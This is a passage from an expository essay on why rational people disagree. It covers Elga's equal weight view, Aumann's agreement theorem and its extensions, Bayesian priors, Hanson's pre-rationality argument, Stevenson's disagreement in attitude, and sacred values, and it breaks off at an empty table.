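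Melchior (2021), in *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement*, states the general condition that a rational listener will accept a conclusion because of an argument only if the chain of reasons reaches premises she already believes or is willing to take on the speaker's word. Ann has plenty of premises that Beth accepts, but she can't get from them to a conclusion about abortion without also relying on something Beth rejects. Lugg could say that Ann should first work on a smaller question, such as when a fetus begins to feel pain. That might well help, but a shared language doesn't guarantee it.

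### Disagreement between equals

Elga introduced Ann and Beth to answer a separate question about how much a person's confidence should change when they learn that someone else disagrees. If disagreement alone obliges both people to suspend judgment, Feldman's resolution applies very widely.

In simple cases, it seems people should split the difference. Christensen imagines five friends at a restaurant who agree to add a 20% tip and divide the bill equally. One calculates in his head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. These two have done this many times before, and when they differed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more this evening. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

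Elga supports this verdict with an argument about horse races. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close finishes, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagree, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right in about seventy. You would conclude that you were the better judge without having learned the result of a single race. That would be absurd even if you really were the better judge, because comparing your opinions with your friend's gives you no evidence of it.

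Elga's "equal weight view" turns this into a rule. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. That probability can differ from 50%. If you knew beforehand that your friend can't think clearly in hot weather, you might have been 80% confident of being right in any disagreement on a hot day, and you should stay 80% confident when one occurs. If your friend says that a share of a modest dinner comes to $280, you can favour your own answer of $28, because you would have expected in advance that an answer which struck you as insane was probably wrong.

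Elga thinks this rule would not make people suspend judgment about nearly everything in politics and philosophy, even though intelligent and well-informed people disagree about these subjects all the time. His reason is that many such disagreements are like Ann and Beth's. At the restaurant, one friend can assess the other's arithmetic without relying on the disputed sum. Ann can't assess Beth in a similar way. Even if she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, infants and rights, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She may think Beth is just as clever and honest as she is, but she doesn't think Beth is equally likely to be right. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

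One might object that Ann is assuming the very things that Beth disputes, and that perhaps she should set aside the whole cluster of issues as one big question. Elga replies that Ann would then lose so much of her moral and political outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. She could still admire Beth's arithmetic or taste in films, but she would need her moral views to decide whether such abilities go with good moral judgment.

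By this reasoning, Ann has no neutral reason to count Beth as an equal, but she has none to count Beth as less reliable either. Elga accepts that his rule gives no definite verdict on the larger dispute. The rule therefore does not require Ann to suspend judgment, but it also does not show that her confidence is justified. Elga concedes that if Ann and Beth agreed about most of politics and differed only over abortion and a few related questions, Ann should give Beth's opinion real weight. He says that such cases are a small portion of heated disagreements but offers no evidence for this, and many people hold views that cut across the usual political lines.

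The rule has another problem, which Elga later acknowledged in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010). Philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement, and a rule that always recommends giving ground can produce incoherent advice when people dispute the rule. Elga then argued that people should give ground on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

### Rational by one's own standards

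*Rationally irresolvable disagreement* (Melchior, 2023) is about when people who disagree could come to agree at all, whereas the equal weight view is about what they ought to believe once they find out that they disagree. Melchior's theory rests on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. A person is objectively rational if she believes what her evidence really supports, and subjectively rational if she believes what she takes it to support. If two people both trust a crystal ball, they can settle a question by consulting it, which is rational in the subjective sense but not in the objective sense.

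Melchior calls a disagreement resolvable if both people have available to them a method that would bring them to agree. A method can be unavailable for uninteresting reasons. For example, the two may have run out of petrol on the way to an expert they both trust, or the decisive experiment may not be possible yet. Stubbornness and dishonesty can also prevent agreement, but that isn't puzzling. Feldman says that if there were no good method for answering the question, two fully rational people would both suspend judgment.

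That leaves the case that interests Melchior. A disagreement is rationally irresolvable if both people are honest and follow their own standards, but no method is available that both of them believe to be a proper way of finding out the answer. This can happen in several ways:

- **Evidence:** they dispute the accuracy of all the available evidence, or accept some of it but disagree about what it supports.
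- **Sources:** they have no source that both consider reliable, or, more rarely, they cannot agree about what a source indicates.
- **Arguments:** they find no argument whose premises both believe, or they agree on premises but not on whether these support the conclusion.

People in such a dispute can look for further evidence about whether their evidence is reliable, but this helps only if they agree about something at some stage.

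Melchior's main example is a dispute like Cain and Abel's, between a creationist who trusts the Bible about the age of the Earth and a scientist who trusts geology. The creationist does not think that any dating method can outweigh scripture, so by her own standards it would be irrational to change her mind. By the scientist's standards, it would be just as irrational for him to change his mind when she quotes scripture. Each response is subjectively rational, and the disagreement does not narrow.

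Small changes to the story would let them agree. The creationist might accept one geological method that can override the Bible, or the scientist might accept one biblical passage that can override geology. Or both might trust a religious leader who is also a trained geologist. So they don't need to share a form of life, or even very much, as long as they share a method that bears on the age of the Earth.

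Unlike the theories of hinges and fundamental principles, this account does not depend on identifying a special class of propositions, since people can disagree in this way about anything. But the creationist counts as subjectively rational however bad her standards are, so calling both people rational in this sense does not mean that their beliefs are equally well supported. Melchior also holds people's standards fixed. Someone who moved to another culture and absorbed its standards might end up agreeing with the people there, but Melchior would still call the original disagreement irresolvable. This is a reasonable way to define the term, but it leaves out the gradual revision that Lugg hoped would settle such disputes.

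### What is left of the quarrel

Distinguishing the weak and strong senses of resolution removes much of the disagreement between Fogelin and Feldman. The dispute between the creationist and the scientist has a rational resolution in the weak sense, because the evidence supports an old Earth and both ought to believe that the Earth is old, but it has none in the strong sense as long as their standards stay the same. Melchior therefore considers Feldman's optimism compatible with the view that such disagreements are irresolvable.

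Part of the dispute remains even about the weak sense. Feldman assumes that what a body of evidence supports doesn't depend on who is judging it, while relativists such as Johnson deny that anyone can judge this from a neutral standpoint. Feldman's assumption is attractive for a question like the age of the Earth, but less obviously right about quotas, because once the two sides agree on the facts, it is hard to say what evidence would show that one of them had given the wrong weight to unfairness to individuals.

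In the strong sense, Hitchcock is right that people can't rule out agreement in advance, but the case of Ann and Beth shows that they can't count on it either. Whether two people reach agreement depends on whether they share common ground relevant to their dispute and, if not, on whether either will revise a starting point in response to argument. Philosophers can describe both outcomes, but finding out how often each occurs requires observing real people.

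## The Bayesian view that lasting disagreement comes from different priors

Probability theory gives a more exact description of people who reason correctly from different starting points. Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. They get from the prior to the posterior by conditioning on the evidence, which means dropping the possibilities it rules out and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest.

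Two people who update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule can still disagree, either because they have different information or because they began with different priors. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, people who fully know each other's opinions cannot disagree just because their information differs. Bayesians therefore tend to trace lasting disagreement between careful people to their priors.

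### Why people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must have equal posterior probabilities for an event if three conditions hold, even if they have different information. First, they have a common prior, so they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Second, each of them conditions on what they have learned. Third, their posteriors for the event are common knowledge, which means that each knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

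Common knowledge sounds impossible to reach, but two people who tell each other their probabilities face to face, and trust each other, have it.

To prove this, let C be the set of ways the world might be, given what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's private information divides C into parts, one for each thing she might have learned. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event is q, it must be q in every part, because otherwise someone would have to allow that it might be something else. The probability in C as a whole is an average of the probabilities in the parts, so it is also q. For each part, p(event and part) = q × p(part), and adding these up gives p(event and C) = q × p(C).

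So a person with Alice's prior who knew only that the world was somewhere in C would give the event probability q. By the same reasoning, a person with Bob's prior and the same information would give it Bob's probability, r. Since Alice and Bob have the same prior, q and r are equal.

Cowen and Hanson (2004) explain the idea in *Are Disagreements Honest?* with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes John is honest and would have reached her conclusion had he seen what she saw, his opinion is evidence about the car. She has no good reason to favor her own impression just because it is hers.

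### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

For example, suppose someone puts one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, face down on a table. Each card is equally likely, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is in {1,4}. Alice learns only whether the card is in {1,2} or in {3,4}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1,2,3} or is the 4. Both know what kind of information the other has. The card is the 1.

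1. Alice knows that the card is 1 or 2, so she says 1/2. She would also have said 1/2 if it had been 3 or 4, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. Alice can infer that the card is not the 4, but she knew that already.
3. Alice repeats 1/2. If she had started with {3,4}, Bob's answer would have left her with only the 3, and she would now have said 0. Bob can therefore infer that she started with {1,2}.
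4. Bob moves to 1/2, and they agree.

Aumann used the same arrangement, with Greek letters for the cards, to show why common knowledge matters. Before anyone speaks, Alice can work out that Bob's probability is 1/3, and Bob that hers is 1/2. They know each other's posteriors and still disagree, but the posteriors are not common knowledge. Bob can't rule out that the card is the 3, and in that case Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

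Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges end in agreement after finitely many steps if the two people have a common prior and there are only finitely many things each might have learned. They also showed that both people can repeat their conflicting probabilities unchanged for any finite number of rounds before agreeing in the next one.

This differs from splitting the difference, which seemed right for the friends dividing a restaurant bill. A review of the 1982 paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which two people change their minds even though they already agree. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, without knowing whether they saw the same one.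 Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin realises that there may have been two heads, and his confidence rises to about 94%.

People can also agree without having pooled everything they know. In another example from the review, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their numbers match. Whatever they rolled, both say 1/6, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's estimates. If one of them announced their number, the other would know whether the two matched.

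### How much the theorem explains

Real people never have perfect common knowledge, but a weaker condition is enough to limit their disagreement. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, state a version of the theorem in which people need only be confident to degree *p* of each other's posteriors, confident to that degree that the other is too, and so on. Their posteriors can then differ by at most 1 − *p*, or five percentage points if *p* is 95%.

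*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four more assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. One is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share, though people might well share a prior without being sure that they do. Another is that they have common knowledge that both of them update by conditioning.

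Real conversations are not much like the ones in the theorem. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be more than three. Cowen and Hanson point out that she could not announce such a prediction to a Bayesian who shared her prior, because he would already have taken her opinion fully into account. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some setting, so one conversation proves little by itself. But people can predict each other's resistance again and again, and it is hard to believe that every conversation has a special setting that makes it rational.

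Different priors may explain lasting disagreement, but so may the way people treat information from others. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), disagreement persisted even when subjects had enough information to reach agreement. The subjects discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not information they received directly. People who do this will go on disagreeing even if they have the same prior.

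Aumann's theorem is valid, so if two people openly disagree for years, at least one of its assumptions must be false in their case. The theorem does not show which one, so finding out takes other evidence. Aumann considered whether such cases count against common priors, since some people respect each other's opinions and still strongly disagree about probabilities. He did not think this was conclusive, because even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic bias.

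### What happens when priors differ

Without a common prior, two people can condition perfectly on the same evidence and still disagree. This is easiest to see with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. When new evidence comes in,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

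The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of ten means the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

Suppose Alice starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a claim is true, and Bob starts with odds of 99 to 1. They make a series of independent observations, and they agree that each is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Each observation then multiplies both people's odds by ten.

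| Observations | Alice's odds | Alice's probability | Bob's odds | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 0.09 | 990 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 0.50 | 9,900 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 0.99 | 990,000 to 1 | 0.999999 |

After two observations, Alice is undecided while Bob is almost certain. After four, both are confident enough that they would act alike for most purposes, but Alice sees about one chance in a hundred that the claim is false, and Bob sees about one in a million. If the claim is that a bridge is safe, they may still disagree about whether to open it. Bob's odds are still 9,801 times Alice's, as they were at the beginning, because the evidence multiplied both by the same amount. If the next four observations pointed just as strongly the other way, Alice's probability would return to 1% and Bob's to 99%.

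Hearing each other's opinions would not help Alice and Bob agree. If Alice knows Bob's prior and has seen the same observations, she can work out his posterior, so she learns nothing new about the claim when he states it.

### When shared evidence brings people together

In the example, the probabilities converge as long as new evidence keeps favouring the truth. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it, if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however different their priors.

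David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out. Two people, Alice and Bob, watch the same endless stream of data. If Alice's prior gives a nonzero probability to every event that Bob's does, Bob should be certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink toward zero. If Bob's prior also gives a nonzero probability to every event that Alice's does, Alice should be certain of this too.

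The condition fails when one person rules out something the other takes seriously. Multiplying prior odds of zero by any number still gives zero. A creationist who gives an old Earth zero probability will therefore never change her mind about its age, even if she conditions perfectly on every fossil. In this framework, a prior of exactly 1 is the closest equivalent to one of Johnson's hinges.

People can also rule out possibilities less obviously. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin lands heads half the time in the long run, and Bob is certain that it does so a third of the time. Neither thinks that any particular run of tosses is impossible. But each has ruled out the long-run frequency that the other expects, so they will disagree about the next toss no matter how many tosses they see.

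In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart relax the Blackwell–Dubins condition slightly and show that a person must then be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarise, but need not be certain of consensus.

A limited amount of shared evidence can also move people's opinions further apart. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, two polling experts predict an election with four candidates, two from each party. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, so he lowers his probability to 1/3. The second expert thinks the first party has chosen the strongest candidate in the race, so she raises hers to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake,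 because with their different priors the same news has a likelihood ratio below one for him and above one for her.

Two people who give a claim the same probability can disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance. Before tossing a fair coin, they consider the claim that either the coin will land heads and it will rain, or the coin will land tails and it will stay dry. Both give this claim a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if it rains, so Alice's probability falls to 10% and Bob's rises to 90%. They already disagreed about the weather, but their answers about the combined claim didn't show it.

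So growing further apart after seeing the same evidence does not by itself show that people are biased, although they do sometimes evaluate evidence in biased ways. These examples show that perfect reasoners can diverge like this, but not how often it happens.

### When people disagree about what the evidence means

The odds example assumed that Alice and Bob agreed on how strongly each observation supported the claim. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) examine what happens when people are slightly unsure what the evidence means.

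Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether a drug works, and they see the results of an endless series of trials. If they knew exactly how often trials come out positive for drugs that work and for drugs that don't, each result would move their odds, and eventually they would both learn the truth. But if they don't know how good the trials are, they can't be sure of those rates. After thousands of trials, they both know that 60% come out positive, and further trials add almost nothing. Their conclusions then depend on how likely each of them originally thought a 60% rate would be if the drug worked and if it didn't. If they started with even odds, and Alice thinks that rate is three times likelier for a drug that works while Bob thinks the reverse, she will end up 75% confident that the drug works and he will end up 25% confident.

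This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which guarantees only that Alice and Bob will agree about how often future trials will come out positive. They still disagree about whether the drug works, which is the question they wanted to answer.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, however little uncertainty two people have about what the evidence means, it can take a form that makes both nearly certain they will end up disagreeing significantly. Each is then nearly sure of learning the truth but thinks the other may well fail to.

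Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this uncertainty can be reasonable, because too many positive results can make someone doubt their source. In their example, a university president is deciding on a promotion. She has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate's three papers there impress her. Five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

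The result depends on the shape of the uncertainty. In the main example of Acemoglu and colleagues, agreement breaks down when people give surprising frequencies a fair amount of probability, but not when that probability falls off as quickly as it does in a normal distribution. Even when opinions eventually diverge, they can stay close for a long time first. The result undermines the claim that enough shared evidence must produce agreement, but since nobody sees infinitely many trials, people in such disputes may still agree throughout the trials they observe.

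Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, describe a case in which people with the same prior and the same information can still disagree. Suppose two doctors think that no improvement, partial improvement and complete improvement are equally likely for a patient. A computer program then reports that complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial improvement. The doctors trust the report but don't know how the program produced it, so they can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Dominiak and colleagues propose that people in such cases adopt the probabilities that fit the report and are nearest to their prior. But several ways of measuring "nearest" agree with Bayes's rule in ordinary cases and give different answers here. One common measure puts the probability of no improvement at about 35%, and another puts it at 33%, so the doctors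 will disagree slightly in this case if they use different measures.

### Whether rational people may have different priors

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that when different priors explain a dispute, they can't both be reasonable. On his view, people who had always had exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann defended the same idea.

Others treat priors more like tastes. Bayesian rules require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but they don't specify which probabilities to start from. An observer who sees only people's actions also can't easily separate their probabilities from their preferences. A man who doesn't buy flood insurance may think a flood is unlikely or may not much mind what he would lose in one. Hanson's later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* replies that these are still different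 beliefs about him. If calling a flood unlikely means something different from caring less about its effects, people are not free to substitute one for the other.

Acemoglu and colleagues mention that the economist Faruk Gul doubted that the common prior makes sense in many applications. Before the deal in a card game, nobody has private information, so it is natural to suppose that the players have the same beliefs. Two adults who disagree about religion were never in that position. Their "prior" is what they would have believed without any of their private information, and it is hard to say what that would be. Cowen and Hanson reply that such counterfactuals are no worse than other things people use to explain opinions, such as principles of reasoning. That may be enough to justify talking about priors, but it doesn't show that people's priors must be the same.

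Another economist, Stephen Morris, argued that some situations allow more than one stable pattern of expectations. When two strangers approach each other in a corridor, both can expect to pass on the left or both on the right, and nothing about the corridor favours either side. So perhaps people with the same information can reasonably start from different expectations. Cowen and Hanson reply that people within any one stable pattern do agree.

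Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so almost any belief follows from some prior. Anyone who thinks some beliefs are irrational must therefore think some priors are irrational too, and can't hold that any prior is as good as any other. Cowen and Hanson add that most people expect a person to keep the same prior from one day to the next. If the reason is that today's self caused tomorrow's, then parents and children should also share a prior, since parents cause their children, and so should all of humanity. This extension is doubtful, because one could equally say that a person should stay consistent because she remembers her reasons, and children don't remember their parents' reasons.

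Cowen and Hanson also ask whether disagreements are honest, meaning whether people meet the standards they apply to others. People readily criticise others for believing flattering things about themselves without good evidence. Yet in one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Cowen and Hanson conclude that people typically disagree because they each assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. Since people disapprove of this in others, typical disagreements are dishonest, though mostly through self-deception.

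The surveys show that many people overrate themselves, but they don't show that this is why people disagree about God or taxes. In Elga's example, Ann distrusts Beth's judgment about abortion because they disagree about other moral questions, not because Ann assumes that she reasons better. Cowen and Hanson could reply that Beth has the same reason to distrust Ann, and that Ann should ask why she ended up with one set of views and Beth with the other.

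### Where priors come from

Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) develops that reply into an argument. Two astronomers have the same data, but one is 80% confident that the universe is finite and the other only 30%. Both reason as good Bayesians, so they attribute their disagreement to different priors. Hanson asks what the first astronomer believes about the origin of her own prior.

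Suppose she thinks her prior was a matter of chance, perhaps because one of her parents passed on a gene for a certain outlook and the other parent's gene would have given her the opposite one. The size of the universe had no effect on which gene she inherited, so learning which one she got should not change anyone's opinion about the universe. But her own opinion depends on it, since she is 80% confident with the gene she got and would have been 30% confident with the other.

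Hanson formalizes this with a "pre-prior", which describes what a person would believe about the world, and about which priors people would get, before knowing her own prior. He requires her actual prior to equal her pre-prior conditioned on the priors that everyone turned out to have. As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* puts it, people should treat the facts about how they were created like any other evidence.

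If the astronomer thinks she and her colleague might just as easily have had each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe, the two priors must therefore give a finite universe the same probability. To keep her different prior, she must believe that it would have favoured a finite universe only if one really was more likely, and that her colleague's prior is a guide to the universe only to the extent that it follows hers. Hanson thinks that neither genetics nor ordinary accounts of upbringing give anyone grounds for believing this about themselves.

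This argument requires only that each person's beliefs about the world fit what that person believes about how those beliefs arose, so it works even if the astronomers have different pre-priors. That makes it harder to dismiss than the claim that rational people must start with the same priors.

An exchange in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* shows how someone might reject Hanson's pre-rationality condition. A critic says that if he had grown up in the Dark Ages, his beliefs would probably have been far less rational. But he thinks that version of himself would have been mistaken, and he sees no reason to treat his date of birth as evidence about the world. Hanson agrees that such a person does not meet his condition. He says he aimed to show that sane people who all accept that the others are sane can't agree to disagree.

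Hanson's conclusion is narrower than it first appears. A scientist and a creationist often each think that the other's upbringing misled them, so they already disagree about the origins of their priors, as his argument requires. The argument is most awkward for people who say that their opponents are just as reasonable as they are but started from different priors.

A critic can also object to the condition itself, because everyone has to begin with some prior and nobody can justify theirs from nothing. If the astronomer's prior doesn't fit her beliefs about its origin, she has to change something, but the condition doesn't specify what. Still, someone who admits that she got a belief from a coin toss should explain why she holds it at full strength. The argument gives people a reason to be less confident in opinions they can trace to luck, even if it doesn't prove that all rational people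 have the same prior.

### Newer agreement theorems

Recent work has relaxed some of Aumann's assumptions. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, replace common knowledge with something close to it and calculate how far apart posteriors can then be. Their results cover people who exchange opinions over a noisy channel, where each may mishear the other. Pacuit and Yang extend the approximate theorem to measures of belief other than probabilities. Both papers make the theorem more realistic but keep the common prior, the assumption that most critics reject.

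Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace the assumption of a common prior. They require only "local consistency", which means roughly that two people looking at the same situation with the same information give the same probabilities. In one of their examples, there are four possible states, *a* to *d*. Alice begins certain that the state is *a* or *b*, and Bob begins certain that it is *c* or *d*. But Bob's beliefs also cover the case where he is wrong. When he learns that the state is *a* or *b*, he gives each a probability of 1/2, as Alice does.

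Yang and Brandenburger prove that people can't openly disagree if they satisfy local consistency and some conditions on how each person's beliefs fit together. Local consistency is a much weaker assumption than a common prior, since people may differ widely about situations they are not in. But it still requires the same information to produce the same probabilities in the situation they are in, which someone who defends different priors would deny.

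Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, lets priors differ but makes an assumption about who can check the facts. If everyone knows that Alice always knows the value of an oil well, nobody can openly disagree with her about it, whatever their priors. Galanis proves that a much weaker assumption is enough. Given what is common knowledge, it need only be possible that someone knows the value is below a certain threshold, and also possible that the same person knows it is above that threshold. That person's estimate would differ between the two cases, so the estimate can't yet be common knowledge.

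This protection may end once she announces her estimate, because the announcement may rule out the cases in which she would have known the answer. Disagreement can then become common knowledge. The result also holds only if someone could, in some circumstances, find out the truth. Geologists can drill a well, and a drug company can run a trial, but nobody has a comparable test for whether groups have moral claims.

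## The view that people rank and weigh values differently

Two people could agree on how probable every claim about taxes is and still vote for different parties, because they want different things. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson based an account of ethics on this possibility in the 1930s and 1940s.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, as when a couple remember their wedding anniversary as falling in different months. They disagree in attitude when they can't both have what they want. In one of Stevenson's examples, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but still wants to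 play.

Most moral disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union wants higher wages and the company doesn't, they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company could afford. But Stevenson thought that the attitudes determine when such a dispute is over. It would end if the two sides agreed on a wage, even if they never agreed on the figures, but it would continue if they agreed on all the figures and still wanted different wages.

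Stevenson thought a reason was a statement likely to change someone's attitude if they believed it. Someone who dislikes policies that burden the poor will probably turn against a tax if they learn that the poor pay most of it. This works only if their attitude depends on what they believe about the tax. When two people would want different things even if they agreed on all the facts, they can influence each other only through what Stevenson called persuasion, such as metaphor, repetition and emotionally loaded words. He concluded that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes, a view that apparently led Yale to deny him tenure.

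Stevenson's colleague Richard Brandt objected that this account treats any consideration that sways someone as relevant. A man might turn against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Most people would say his club has nothing to do with the question. Stevenson replied that calling a reason irrelevant is a moral judgment about what ought to influence people, whereas he was only describing how they argue.

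That answers Brandt, but it also draws attention to how much people criticise each other's values. They point out that a value conflicts with something else the person cares about, or that the person got it from someone they no longer respect. Stevenson could accept all this, and he thought people should treat their moral judgments as open to correction. But each criticism appeals to something the listener already cares about. John's mother might remind him that he wants to be a pianist and needs his fingers. If he doesn't want to be one, she will have to appeal to something else he cares about.

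### How weights alone produce disagreement

In Bench-Capon's tax debate, both sides value equality and enterprise. Suppose they also agree that raising taxes scores 8 out of 10 on equality and 3 on enterprise, while cutting taxes scores 4 and 9. Each person gives equality a weight *w* and enterprise the remaining 1 − *w*, multiplies each score by its weight, and adds the results:

- Raising taxes: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
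- Cutting taxes: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

Raising taxes scores higher only if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 9 − 5*w*, so *w* must exceed 0.6. A person who gives equality a weight of 0.55 and another who gives it 0.7 both think equality matters more than enterprise, but they support opposite policies.

Facts can still change the result. If new research convinced everyone that raising taxes deserved a 5 on enterprise, the threshold would fall to 0.5. The person at 0.55 would then agree with the person at 0.7, but someone at 0.3 would still want to cut taxes.

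A new option can also help. The table uses the original scores and adds a compromise that scores 7 on both values.

| Weight on equality | Raise taxes | Cut taxes | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

Everyone whose weight on equality is between 0.4 and 0.8 prefers the compromise, so people can agree on a policy without agreeing on their weights. If one policy scored highest on both values, everyone would prefer it regardless of their weights.

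A weight means little unless we know the scales. If people scored enterprise out of 20, both enterprise scores would double and the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, even though nobody's priorities had changed. So we need to know how much of one good a person would give up for a given amount of the other.

### Values that seem to have no common scale

The calculation assumes that people can compare a gain in equality with a gain in enterprise. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that such comparisons were impossible in many moral debates. In *After Virtue* (1981), quoted in *Moral debate per Alasdair MacIntyre* (2020), he writes that the rival arguments are all valid, or easy to make valid, but that their premises use such different moral concepts that we have no rational way to weigh one against another. In one of his examples, one side argues from justice that the state should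 fund health care and education through taxes, so that everyone has an equal chance to develop their talents. The other argues from freedom that doctors and patients should be able to deal with each other on whatever terms they choose.

The economist Amartya Sen gives a simpler case in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla spent months making it. Nobody disputes these facts. A utilitarian would probably give the flute to Anne, an egalitarian to Bob and a libertarian to Carla. Sen thinks each child has a serious claim and that there may be no uniquely just answer. He recommends comparing the available options, which people can often do without agreeing on what perfect justice would be.

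One can object that the story leaves out details that would normally settle the matter, such as who owned the wood and whether Carla had promised the flute to anyone. A libertarian would add that if the flute is Carla's, nobody else has the right to decide who gets it. Bob could reply that this assumes ownership matters more than need, which is what he disputes. Still, real disputes come with such details, and one claim often looks much stronger once people know them.

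MacIntyre still saw hope for moral argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he criticised modern society as a "culture of emotivism", in which people use moral language to manipulate each other while claiming to be objective. He thought people could do better, and Fuller, in *Incommensurability*, describes him as holding that there are rational ways to overcome moral differences.

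Love of All Wisdom's *How can traditions be commensurable* (2018) explains that a moral or intellectual tradition can run into a crisis when it fails by its own standards. If a rival can account for the failure better than the tradition can, the tradition's followers have a reason of their own to take the rival seriously. This is a more promising way to criticise deeply held values than attacking them from outside, but it requires one side to be in trouble by its own standards, and both traditions may be doing well enough to carry on.

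### People who refuse to trade

Some people rank values in a way that no set of weights can represent. Suppose a woman ranks policies by equality first and uses enterprise only to break ties. She will not accept any loss of equality, however much enterprise she is offered in return. If the possible gain in enterprise is unlimited, any weight on equality below 1 implies that she would give up some equality for a large enough gain. A weight of exactly 1 would mean that she doesn't care about enterprise at all, but she prefers more of it when two policies are tied on equality.

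Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments that people refuse to trade for material benefits. Some researchers doubted that such refusals were sincere. In laboratory experiments, which mostly used North American students and unrealistic scenarios, people responded to such trades with outrage, but it was fairly easy to change their minds. The sceptics called these values "pseudosacred".

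Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea on people with more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Ginges and colleagues called participants moral absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

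Each participant read one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. One was a basic two-state deal that required a painful compromise. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. These are the offers from one experiment with each group:

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
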